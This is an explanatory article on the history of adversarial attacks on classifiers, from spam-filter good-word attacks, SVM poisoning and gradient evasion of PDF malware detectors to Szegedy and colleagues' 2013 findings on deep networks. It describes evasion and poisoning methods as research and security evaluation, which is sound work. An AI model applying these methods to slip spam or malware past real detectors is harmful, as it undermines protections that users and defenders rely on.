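# Adversarial attacks on machine learning models, from 2012 and 2013 to FGSM, Carlini-Wagner and PGD

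## What is an adversarial example, and how is an attack described?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. An adversarial attack is a procedure for finding such a change. The best-known cases are images. *Adversarial Robustness*, a tutorial by Mądry and Kolter for machine learning researchers, shows a photograph that a neural network labels "pig" with 91% confidence. When a faint pattern of noise, scaled down by a factor of 200, is added to the photograph, the network labels it "airliner" with 99% confidence, though a person still sees the same pig. The noise looks random, but an attack computed it to cause the misclassification.

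Attacks of this sort are older than today's neural networks. From about 2004, researchers studied how spammers could get messages past statistical filters. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that deep networks for recognising images were also vulnerable, and coined the term "adversarial examples". Researchers still use three later attack methods as reference points: the fast gradient sign method (2014), the Carlini-Wagner attack (2016) and projected gradient descent (2017).

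Adversarial attacks clearly matter for models that face real opponents, such as spammers and malware writers. For other models, an attack is still a good way to learn how badly they can fail, because it searches for failures directly, while random tests can miss rare ones. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

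### From pixels to an answer

A classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers, and assigns it one of a fixed set of classes. For a grey-scale image, each number is the brightness of one pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. A colour image has three numbers per pixel. A neural network passes the list through layers of arithmetic that depend on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights (θ), and produces one raw score per class. These scores are called logits, written Z(x).

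The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so the outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. For instance, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit.

Training also needs a measure of how wrong an answer is, called the loss and written L(θ, x, y), where y is the correct label. For classifiers, the loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In the example above, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

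A gradient is a list of slopes. For each of many adjustable numbers, it records how fast the loss rises as that number rises. During training the adjustable numbers are the weights: the training program computes the gradient with respect to the weights, moves them a short way in the opposite direction so that the loss falls, and repeats this over many labelled examples. An attack uses the same machinery with the roles changed. It holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input. This input gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the pixels raises the loss fastest. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes, put the two problems side by side, with δ for the perturbation, the change added to the input:

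- Training: choose θ to minimise L(θ, x, y).
- Attack: choose an allowed δ to maximise L(θ, x + δ, y).

So anyone who can train a network already has most of the software for attacking it. The comparison also makes adversarial examples somewhat less surprising. Ordinary training lowers the average loss on typical inputs, and as Mądry and colleagues point out, that objective doesn't account for an adversary. A low average loss doesn't guarantee a low loss on the worst input near a given image.

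### Smallest change or most damage

The attack problem comes in two forms. One looks for the smallest perturbation that causes the error. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write it this way, where C(x + δ) is the label that the classifier assigns and t is the label the attacker wants:

- Minimise the size of δ, subject to C(x + δ) = t and every value of x + δ lying between 0 and 1.

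The other form fixes a budget ε, the largest perturbation allowed, and looks for the most damage within it:

- Maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to the size of δ being at most ε and every value of x + δ lying between 0 and 1.

A smallest-change attack returns a distance for each image. A budget attack returns a success or a failure for each image, and its results over a whole test set give the robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under that attack and budget. The true smallest distance to any wrong class for every image would also give the worst-case accuracy at every budget, but nobody can compute those distances exactly for a large network. If an attack finds an error at distance 0.3, the smallest distance is at most 0.3, but an attack that finds nothing may have missed an error that exists.

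Whether to use the smallest change that fools the model or the strongest attack within a budget, meaning a limit on the size of the change, depends on the purpose. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, calls it a misconception that adversarial examples should change the input as little as possible. Minimal changes are useful for studying how sensitive a model is, but a real attacker with budget left would continue past the point where the answer flips, until the model gives the wrong class with high confidence. For security tests, Biggio and Roli therefore recommend attacks that use the whole budget, repeated at larger and larger budgets to see how quickly accuracy falls.

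Both forms require pixel values to stay between 0 and 1, a condition called a box constraint. Without it, the answer might not be an image, since no file can store a pixel darker than black or brighter than full intensity. An attacker can also use the constraint to leave the background of a picture unchanged, by setting the lower and upper limits of each background pixel to its present value. Image files hold whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to get the 0-to-1 scale, so the finished adversarial image needs rounding. Carlini and Wagner note that rounding rarely matters for changes as large as 0.1, but that they could not ignore it for the much smaller changes their own attacks found.

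### Three measures of size

"Size" has so far had no definition. Three measures are common, and all belong to the family of Lp norms. The L0 norm counts how many values change. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. (L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change leaves the count where it was, but the name has stuck.)

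A classifier with two inputs is enough to show how they differ. Suppose it computes the score 3·x1 + 4·x2 and changes its answer when this score rises by 5. Ignoring the box constraint, what is the smallest change to the inputs that flips the answer?

Under L2, the shortest route follows the gradient of the score, which is (3, 4) everywhere. The gradient has length 5, so the score rises by 5 for each unit of distance, and a step of length 1 is enough. That step is δ = (0.6, 0.8), since 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. L∞ counts only the largest single change, so moving x1 by the same amount as x2 doesn't increase the size of the perturbation, and both should move together. Each unit then adds 3 + 4 = 7 to the score, and the answer changes when both values have risen by 5/7, or about 0.71. L0 counts how many values change, and changing one is enough. Raising x2 alone by 1.25 works, because 4 × 1.25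 = 5. Raising x1 alone by about 1.67 also works and has the same L0 size, though it is a larger change under L2 and L∞.

| Perturbation (δ) | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 2 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| (0, 1.25) | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

In the budget form, with an L∞ budget of 0.5, the attacker's best move is (0.5, 0.5). This raises the score by only 3.5, so the attack fails. With a budget of 0.8, the score can rise by 5.6, which is enough for the attack to succeed.

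If x1 and x2 are pixels, the box constraint keeps each value between 0 and 1. Neither can rise by 1.25, so the one-pixel solution is impossible and the attacker has to change both. The perturbation (0.6, 0.8) is possible only if x1 starts at 0.4 or below and x2 at 0.2 or below. The problem is harder still in a deep network, where the gradient changes from point to point and no simple formula gives the answer, so attacks on these networks are search procedures.

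Most experiments in this field use one of three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains grey-scale pictures of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 32 by 32 pixels, also in ten classes. ImageNet is much harder to classify, with large colour photographs in 1,000 classes. The ImageNet network that Carlini and Wagner attacked takes as input 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 268,203 numbers for each photograph.

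The norms differ much more on inputs of this length than on inputs with two values. Adding 0.1 to each of the 784 values of an MNIST image gives a perturbation of size 0.1 in L∞, 2.8 in L2 and 784 in L0. Changing a single pixel from black to white gives a perturbation of size 1 in all three. Which change is smaller depends on the norm, so a budget is meaningful only if its norm is specified.

### What the norms miss

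δ is kept small because the correct answer should then stay the same. A pig with a little noise on it is still a pig. Norms are an imperfect proxy for whether the correct answer has changed. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives a simple counterexample. People hardly notice when a picture is slightly rotated or shifted, but nearly every pixel changes and the Lp distance is large. Conversely, erasing a few important edges can change what people see while keeping the norm of δ small.

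Researchers have long known this, but most have kept using pixel norms. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a survey of 32 papers, 27 of which used pixel norms in their attacks. Half of the 27 used them because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception well. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026) still describes L1 (the sum of the absolute changes), L2 and L∞ as the default choices, usually made without further investigation. But a better substitute is hard to find. In *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for collecting people's judgements of altered images, the image-quality measure that agreed best with the human ratings rarely reached a correlation above 0.3.

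The case for norms is that they are exact, so two laboratories can run the same test. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded attacks are "highly limited" as a picture of real threats, but argue that a model that fails against them will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. That seems right, but a model that withstands every L∞ perturbation of 0.03 may still misclassify a rotated photograph.

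### The attacker's goal, knowledge and capability

A norm and a budget describe what the attacker may do to an input. A full description also covers what the attacker wants and knows, and security researchers call it a threat model. Carlini and colleagues ask for a threat model with every proposed defence, even one with no security purpose, because without it a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

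An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs the class the attacker chose. If the attacker wants an image of a pig classified as an airliner, an output of "tractor" is a failure. Targeted attacks are harder, but they can also be used to carry out an untargeted attack, since an attacker can target each wrong class in turn and keep the result that needed the smallest change. The distinction hardly arises in malware detection, where there are two classes and the defender worries about malicious programs being classified as harmless.

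The word "targeted" has a different meaning in older security papers, where it refers to the choice of victim. An attack was targeted if it aimed at particular samples or a particular user, and indiscriminate if it aimed at any sample or user. Biggio and Roli keep this usage and call the choice of output class "error-specific" or "error-generic". Work on deep networks generally uses "targeted" for the choice of output class, but the older sense is still used in places. For example, the current taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines "targeted poisoning" as an attack on a few chosen samples.

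An attacker's knowledge of the model can range from complete to very limited. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute the input gradient. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be probabilities or only a label. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. Biggio and Roli observe that even a black-box attacker knows something about the model. For example, anyone who attacks a classifier of animals knows that it was trained on pictures of animals and that its inputs are pixels. Researchers still usually test defences against white-box attackers, following Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography from 1883 that a system's security must not depend on keeping its design secret. The system may depend on a small secret that the defender can easily replace, such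 as an encryption key.

Capability describes which part of the system the attacker can reach. Evasion attacks, which include adversarial examples, change the inputs to a trained model. Poisoning attacks change the training data to corrupt the model itself, as researchers demonstrated in 2012 on support vector machines, a type of classifier widely used before deep networks. Backdoor attacks usually need access both during and after training, because the attacker plants a trigger pattern in the training data and later presents an input that contains it.

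An attacker's capability also depends on the type of input. An attacker of an image classifier can usually change each pixel freely, limited only by a bound on the norm of the change. An attacker modifying a malicious program has to keep it working, and may be able to add code to the file but not remove any. The change may not need to be small, as long as the program still does its damage.

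## How were spam filters and malware detectors attacked before 2014?

Statistical spam filters learn from labelled email which words are typical of spam and which are typical of ordinary messages. Spammers soon learned to evade them by misspelling telltale words, so that "cheap" became "che4p", and by padding their messages with harmless words. By 2006 many had moved the text into an attached picture. When filters began to extract text from pictures, spammers added random noise to the pictures so that the software could no longer read the text. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, describe this as an arms race in which each side reacts to the other's last move. Researchers hoped to get ahead by working out the best attack on a filter before the spammers did.

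### Good words

A common type of filter, called naive Bayes, gives each message a score and blocks the message if the score is above a threshold. In its simplest form, the score is a sum with one term for each word in the message:

- score = ln(P(spam) / P(legitimate)) + the sum, over the words, of ln(P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate))

Here P(word | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain the word. A word that is 20 times as common in legitimate email as in spam adds ln(1/20), or about −3, to the score. If a spam message scores 6 above the threshold, adding two such words gets it through the filter. The filter is "naive" because it ignores connections between words, so a word has the same effect in every message and an attacker can reuse one short list of good words.

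*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who knows the filter completely. The spammer gains if a message gets through but incurs a penalty for each change, and so looks for the set of changes with the smallest total penalty that brings the message's spam score below the threshold. Finding that set is a hard combinatorial problem in general. If the spammer can only add words and each carries the same penalty, however, the spammer can simply add the words that lower the score most, in order. In tests on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list, the filter missed 94 spam messages without an attack, all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each, and 408 when the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead.

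As a defence, the same paper proposed a filter that also estimates the chance that a spammer produced each incoming message by disguising another one. It missed only 93 of the messages with added words. However, the calculation assumes that the filter's designer knows the spammer's costs and strategy, and that the spammer expects an ordinary filter. When Dalvi and colleagues simulated many rounds of the word-adding game, it never reached a stable state. Words that the spammer had used heavily became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them, and after a round of disuse they became signs of legitimate mail again.

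Spammers rarely know a filter's weights, so Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek studied how much an attacker could do without them. For *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005), they trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters add up word weights, but the maximum entropy filter chooses its weights specifically to separate spam from legitimate email. They then estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to each message to get half of the blocked spam through.

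Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because spammers were already using them. Common English words worked, but the attacker needed at least 845 of them. Attackers needed far fewer words if they chose ones that were frequent in ordinary text but rare in a public collection of spam. With the best choice of ordinary text, 112 words were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy.

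An attacker who can send test messages can do better still. The attacker starts with a legitimate message and a spam message, and changes the first into the second one word at a time until the filter blocks it. The attacker then adds each dictionary word separately to this barely blocked message, and any word that gets it through is a good word. A longer search also finds the strongest good words by testing them against words that push the score toward spam.

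| Attack | Naive Bayes: words needed (test messages) | Maximum entropy: words needed (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| No test messages | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Even in these simple models, accuracy on normal inputs was a poor guide to security. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the other filter on ordinary email, but it had some very large weights, which made it easier to beat once the attacker could find them.

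Frequent retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective. In their test, an attacker who could add up to 100 words to a message cut the amount of blocked spam by 63% to more than 99%, depending on the filter and the word list. After being retrained on some of the altered messages, the filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. Retraining works only if the filter's owner can do it faster than spammers can find new words.

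In a companion paper, *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005), they studied how close an attacker can come to the minimum number of changes needed to evade a filter that returns only "spam" or "legitimate". Their algorithm starts from a legitimate message and makes it more like the spam that the attacker wants to send. It undoes one difference at a time, or replaces two differences with a single new one, as long as the filter still classifies the result as legitimate. They proved that for linear filters whose features are the presence or absence of words, this search always ends with at most twice the minimum number of changes. In the experiments, more than half of the results were within 17% of the minimum, and none was more than 50% above it. The typical number of test messages ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000. The search couldn't start in 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28%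 against maximum entropy, because the attacker couldn't find an initial pair of messages on opposite sides of the filter's decision boundary.

They proved that, for these filters, even deciding whether a particular word can ever change the answer is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. An attacker can still find a way to evade a filter with few changes to a message, because that takes only partial knowledge of the filter.

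### Attacks on the training data

Retraining has a danger of its own: an attacker may be able to supply some of the new training data. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, took this possibility into account in a classification of attacks that security researchers still build on. Their main example is an intrusion detection system, a program that watches network traffic for break-ins. They sorted attacks by three questions:

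- Does the attacker influence training? A causative attack does. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes the finished model.
- What goes wrong? An integrity attack gets something harmful accepted. An availability attack causes so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes useless.
- How specific is the aim? An attack may be targeted or indiscriminate, in the older sense of those words.

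Adding good words to spam is an exploratory integrity attack. A causative availability attack might train the detector to reject so many legitimate connections that its administrators switch it off. Barreno and colleagues noted that a system that learns continuously adapts better to change but may also be easier to attack causatively. They suggested several defences, such as randomly varying the model's decision boundary, but described this part of their paper as speculative.

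Causative attacks are now usually called poisoning. In 2012, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, showed how to compute a harmful training example instead of guessing one. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. It classifies an input x by the sign of a score g(x), called the discriminant function:

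- g(x) = the sum, over the training examples, of αi · yi · k(x, xi), plus b

The label yi of training example xi is +1 or −1, and the kernel k measures how similar two inputs are. Training sets the weights αi and the constant b. Only examples on the edge of the margin or on the wrong side of that edge get a weight above zero. These examples are called support vectors, and only they determine the boundary.

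The attacker adds one example, xc, with a fixed label. Its purpose is to make the retrained SVM perform as badly as possible on a separate set of validation examples that the attacker has collected. The measure of bad performance is the hinge loss, which is zero for an example classified correctly with room to spare and grows steadily as the example moves towards the wrong side and beyond:

- Choose xc to maximise the sum, over the validation examples, of max(0, 1 − yk · g(xk)), where g comes from an SVM trained on the original data plus xc.

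To increase this function, the attacker needs its gradient with respect to xc. Part of the gradient is easy to compute because xc appears directly in the formula for g. The rest is harder because every change to xc leads to a different trained model, with new values of α and b. Retraining the SVM separately for a tiny change in each of an image's 784 pixels would be very slow.

The researchers avoided this by using two conditions that the trained solution satisfies. Every support vector exactly on the edge of the margin has yi · g(xi) = 1, and the sum of all the αi · yi is zero. If xc moves very slightly and no example changes its role, so that those on the edge stay on it, both conditions must still hold after retraining. Differentiating them gives a small system of linear equations, whose solution gives the rates at which b and each α change as xc moves. The chain rule combines these rates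 with the easy part to give the full gradient.

The attack starts from a copy of an ordinary example with its label flipped. It moves the example a small fixed distance along the gradient, updates the SVM, computes a new gradient, and repeats until the loss stops rising meaningfully. The steps must be small because the gradient calculation is valid only while no example changes its role in the SVM.

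Biggio and colleagues tested the method on pairs of MNIST digits (7 and 1, 9 and 8, 4 and 0), with 100 training images for each run. In the runs they show in detail, a single added image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Flipping the label of one image without changing the image did much less damage. The attack also changed the images in recognisable ways, such as straightening the lower part of a 7 labelled as a 1. Adding more poisoned images raised the error further, though the results varied a lot between runs.

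These figures are large for one image in a hundred, but the conditions favoured the attacker, who knew all the training data and could choose the added example's label. The researchers pointed out that a spammer can send any message to a filter that learns from its users, but can't make the users give it the label the attack requires. The training sets were also tiny, so one image had far more influence than it would among millions.

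### Why nonlinear models looked safer

The attacks on spam filters depended on words having fixed weights. Words have no fixed weights in a nonlinear classifier, so an attacker has no list of them to steal. A popular choice was an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, in which the similarity of two inputs falls with the distance between them: k(x, xi) = exp(−γ‖x − xi‖²), where γ controls how fast it falls. The effect of adding a word or a piece of code then depends on everything else in the input. According to Biggio and Roli, the idea that nonlinear classifiers might be more robust against evasion was becoming popular by about 2010.

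Šrndić and Laskov (2013), in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, trained an SVM with an RBF kernel to recognise malicious PDF files from their internal structure. It missed 44 of about 38,000 malicious files and wrongly flagged 10 of about 90,000 harmless ones. They then attacked their own detector, assuming an attacker who knew the model completely but could only add content to a file. Their strongest attack succeeded on 0.025% of the malicious files. They said they had no rigorous explanation for this, but suspected that the RBF kernel's nonlinear transformation was too hard for an attacker to invert.

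In a trial on newly submitted files, Šrndić and Laskov found that the detector missed 1,842 malicious files in a single week. All of them had the same internal structure, so the detector represented them as a single point, which lay just on the benign side of its decision boundary. Misclassifying that point raised the share of malware missed that week to 37%. The detector caught a similar group of files that had 11 additional structural elements. The files probably came from one source that was generating variants automatically.

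Biggio and Roli argue that nonlinearity was the wrong explanation, and that the attack failed because it was suited to linear classifiers. An attacker needs only the gradient of the classifier's score g(x) with respect to the input, and does not have to invert the transformation. This gradient is available for any classifier whose score changes smoothly.

### The evasion attack of 2013

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) turned this idea into a general method. In the paper's notation, g(x) is positive for inputs classified as malicious and negative for those classified as legitimate. The attacker has a malicious input x0, which the classifier detects, and looks for a changed version x:

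- Minimise g(x), subject to the distance between x and x0 being at most dmax.

This is a budget attack, with dmax as the budget. It goes on lowering g(x) after x has crossed the boundary, because a defender could catch an input that only just crosses by moving the threshold slightly. Step by step, it works as follows:

1. Start with x equal to x0.
2. Compute the gradient of g at x and scale it to length 1.
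3. Move x a distance t in the opposite direction, so that g falls.
4. If x is now further than dmax from x0, move it back to the edge of the allowed region. This is called projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a step brings no meaningful improvement.

The loop has the same basic form as projected gradient descent, which became the standard attack on deep networks after 2017. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights and is the same at every point. For an RBF SVM, it is a weighted sum of the differences between x and the support vectors. For a neural network, it is computed layer by layer with the chain rule. When features are whole numbers, such as keyword counts, a small step along the gradient would give an impossible input, so the attack instead makes the permitted change that most closely follows the gradient and still improves the result.

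Plain descent has a weakness, however. Training fixes the shape of g only where there are training examples. Elsewhere g can have almost any shape, and the descent may wander into an empty region and stop there, with x still classified as malicious. To prevent this, Biggio and colleagues added a second term, which they called mimicry:

- Minimise g(x) − (λ/n) × the sum, over n known legitimate examples, of k((x − xi)/h), within the same distance limit.

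Here k is large when x is close to the legitimate example xi and shrinks with distance, at a rate that h controls. The sum therefore estimates the density of legitimate examples around x. λ sets how strongly the attack pulls x towards them, and with λ = 0 the attack is plain descent. Mimicking legitimate examples makes the route less direct, so the attacker may need more changes to reach the same value of g.

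The method also needs the gradient of g, which an attacker without access to the model can't compute. The paper's solution was for the attacker to train a substitute model, called a surrogate. In this scenario, the attacker knows which features the target uses and what type of classifier it is, but not its weights or training data. The attacker collects examples similar to the training data, gets labels for them from the target if possible, and trains the surrogate on them. The attacker then runs the attack on the surrogate, hoping the result will also fool the target.

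### A handwritten 3 and a malicious PDF

In the first experiment, Biggio and colleagues trained a linear SVM on 100 MNIST images to tell 3s from 7s, and then changed a 3 until the SVM classified it as a 7. They limited the sum of the changes in brightness to roughly the equivalent of turning 20 pixels from black to white. Without mimicry, the SVM confidently classified the image as a 7 even though it only weakly resembled one. With mimicry (λ = 10), the score g fell more slowly and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits. Biggio and Roli later described these as the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear models when arguing that their work came before the work on deep networks, but the classifier in this experiment was linear.

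The second experiment was closer to a real attack. The team collected 500 malicious PDF files and 500 harmless ones, and randomly split them into equal training and test sets five times. The classifiers' input for each file was a list of about 100 numbers, which recorded how often each keyword occurred in the file's internal code. An attacker could only raise these counts, because removing an object from a PDF tends to break the file, while the format allows anyone to append a new version of the document with extra objects. The distance limit was the maximum number of keywords an attacker could add, and it ranged from 0 to 50. The team set every classifier's threshold so that it misclassified 0.5% of harmless files as malicious.

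The attack almost always evaded the linear SVMs after 5 to 10 additions, whatever their training settings. Because a linear model's gradient is constant, the attack kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight, usually /Linearized, until it reached the experiment's limit of 100 per keyword. If it had additions left, it moved on to the next best keyword. The RBF SVMs took somewhat more additions to evade but showed a similar pattern.

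Attacks built using the surrogates succeeded only slightly less often than attacks built with full knowledge of the target model, even though each surrogate was trained on only 100 files, a fifth of the number used to train the target. This was an early case of what researchers now call transfer, in which an input made to fool one model also fools another. The test was fairly easy, because each surrogate used the same features and the same type of classifier as the target, and its training files came from the same collection.

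The neural networks seemed much safer. Against most malicious files, plain descent stopped after a few steps without finding a way past them. The reason lies in the shape of their output. These small networks had one hidden layer, and they computed their final score with the sigmoid function:

- g = 1 / (1 + e^(−h)), where h is the weighted sum that reaches the output

(This h is unrelated to the h in the mimicry term.) The slope of g with respect to h is g(1 − g). At h = 0, where g is 0.5, midway between benign and malicious, the slope is 0.25. At h = 10, where g is nearly 1 and the file is classified as malicious, the slope is about 0.000045, roughly 5,500 times smaller. Reducing h from 10 to 9 is progress for the attacker, but it lowers g by less than 0.0001. The algorithm scales its gradients to length 1, so a small slope doesn't by itself shorten the steps. But it makes the improvement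 from each step tiny, and the algorithm stops when the improvement is too small.

The mimicry term gave the attack a direction to follow even where g is flat, because it depends on the distance to legitimate files and not on the network's output. With λ = 500, the attacks on the neural networks succeeded far more often, both with full knowledge and with surrogates. Mimicry also helped against some of the RBF SVMs, where plain descent had been getting stuck. It made the attack less effective against linear SVMs, where plain descent already worked. The networks' apparent robustness had come largely from a lack of usable gradients, a problem that returned with several later defences for deep networks.

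The PDF experiment worked with keyword counts, but a real attacker also has to produce a file that matches the new counts. Biggio and colleagues argued that this is straightforward in this case. For example, inserting comments raises the /Comment count, and adding pages can raise the /PageLayout count. They warned that other detectors use features that are much harder to translate back into a working file.

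In the same year, Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto, in *Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb*, built real files with a technique they called reverse mimicry. The attacker hides malicious content in a harmless PDF, which hardly changes its structure, instead of making a malicious PDF look harmless. The technique requires no gradient, and they reported that it easily defeated detectors that rely on a file's structure.

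According to Biggio and Roli, Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack themselves on the nonlinear PDF detectors and found them vulnerable after all. The 2013 evasion paper had already suggested two ways to strengthen such classifiers. One was to draw the boundary more tightly around the legitimate examples, so that an attacker would have to imitate them closely, which may be impossible for a file that must still carry a working exploit. The other was to add attack samples to the training set, an idea that later developed into adversarial training. The researchers expected that any gain in security would probably come with more false alarms.

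## What did Szegedy and colleagues find in deep networks in 2013?

The evasion attack of 2013 came from security researchers who wanted to know how malware could get past a detector. Later that year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) arrived at a similar method while trying to understand what deep networks learn. The seven researchers, who worked at Google, New York University, the University of Montreal and Facebook, posted their paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, online on 21 December 2013. Interest in deep networks was high because a network now known as AlexNet had won the ImageNet image recognition competition the year before.

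Part of the paper is about the units inside a network. To interpret a unit, researchers would collect the images that activated it most and look for what they had in common. Szegedy and colleagues did the same for random combinations of units and found that the resulting groups of images looked just as meaningful, which cast doubt on the idea that each unit stands for one recognisable feature. But this method shows only how a network responds to a set of real images, and Szegedy's group also wanted to know how it responds to images very close to those.

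Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter the network's answer. They expected, according to Biggio and Roli, changes to the background or the shape of the object. Instead, the changes were almost invisible.

### The belief under test

One argument for deep networks was that they can generalise far from their training data. For example, a network may recognise an object from a new viewpoint, even though the pixels differ greatly from those in the training images. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that this argument assumes networks can also do something easier, which is to generalise to inputs very close to the training data. If x is a training image and x + δ is so close to it that the two look identical, the network should still give the correct class a high probability. Many kernel methods, the family that includes support vector machines, rely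 on the same assumption.

The assumption is reasonable, and random tests tend to support it. Many image classifiers of the time were trained on slightly distorted copies of each image to make them more robust, but those distortions were not chosen to target the model's weaknesses. Szegedy and colleagues used optimisation to search directly for distortions that made the model fail.

### The L-BFGS attack

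They posed the targeted form of the smallest-change problem, which is to find the δ with the smallest L2 norm that makes the network assign x + δ to a chosen wrong class t.

The condition on the class is hard to handle, because the predicted label jumps from one class to another and has no useful gradient. The researchers replaced it with a loss, which changes smoothly:

- Minimise c·|δ| + L(θ, x + δ, t), subject to every value of x + δ lying between 0 and 1.

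The loss is low when the network is confident that the image belongs to the target class t. The constant c sets how heavily changes to the image are penalised. The researchers searched over values of c, solving the problem for each one with box-constrained L-BFGS. This optimisation method uses its last few steps and gradients to estimate how the function curves, so it chooses better steps than plain gradient descent, and it keeps every pixel value within its limits. The procedure would find the exact answer if the loss were convex, meaning it had a single valley. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so the result is an approximation.

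The paper describes a search for the "minimum c" that produces the target class, which, taken literally, is backwards. Because c multiplies the size of the change, a small c penalizes large changes only lightly, and the smallest successful change comes from the largest c that still produces that class.

A one-pixel image can show this. Suppose the pixel starts at 0 and there are two classes. The target class's logit starts 2 below the other and rises by 4 relative to it for each unit of brightness, so the predicted class changes at δ = 0.5. The table gives the best δ for several values of c, using the squared distance, as Carlini and Wagner do when they restate the attack.

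| c | Best δ | Target class reached? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | No |
| 1.9 | 0.51 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.67 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | Yes |

At c = 4 the penalty on the size of the change is too large, so the attack stops before it succeeds. Just below c = 2 it barely succeeds, and any smaller c makes the change larger than necessary. "Minimum c" would be right if c multiplied the loss instead of the distance. Carlini and Wagner avoid the problem by describing the search as one for the c that gives the smallest distance.

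### Dogs, buses and digits become something else

Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as the root mean square of the changes to the pixel values, which is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values. Unlike the L2 norm, this measure doesn't grow just because an image has more pixels.

Szegedy and colleagues altered varied, correctly classified photographs so that AlexNet labelled them "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an image file. They had to magnify the differences tenfold to show them in print. They chose the examples at random rather than picking images that were easy to attack. They also added a car classifier to a network with about a billion parameters, which had been trained without labels on some 10 million YouTube images. After small changes to pictures of cars, the network no longer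 recognised them.

Szegedy and colleagues reported that they found an adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network they studied. They called the changes both "imperceptible" and "hardly perceptible", but reported no test with human viewers. The changes to ImageNet photographs were so small that this description is easy to accept. On MNIST the changes were about ten times larger and visible, although the digits remained readable.

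In the MNIST experiments, the researchers compared the vulnerability of six models by measuring the average distortion needed to reduce each model's accuracy on the training images to 0%. Three were linear classifiers trained with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Two were networks with two hidden layers. The last was a classifier on top of a layer first trained as an autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct its input.

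| Model | Error on unaltered test images | Distortion for 0% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, very strong weight decay | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder with classifier | 1.9% | 0.086 |

The deep networks made far fewer ordinary errors than the linear classifier with weak weight decay, but they were about as easy to attack. Stronger weight decay made the linear classifiers harder to attack but much less accurate. *Intriguing properties* thus showed that the weakness wasn't specific to deep networks, but *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which introduced the fast gradient sign method, notes that people had often interpreted the results as a flaw in deep networks in particular.

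Random noise did much less harm. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 16 times the distortion used against the larger network, made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. So the direction of a change matters far more than its size, and an adversarial direction is very hard to find by chance. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in low-probability "pockets" close to almost every image. Other researchers soon proposed different explanations.

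### One network's errors fool another

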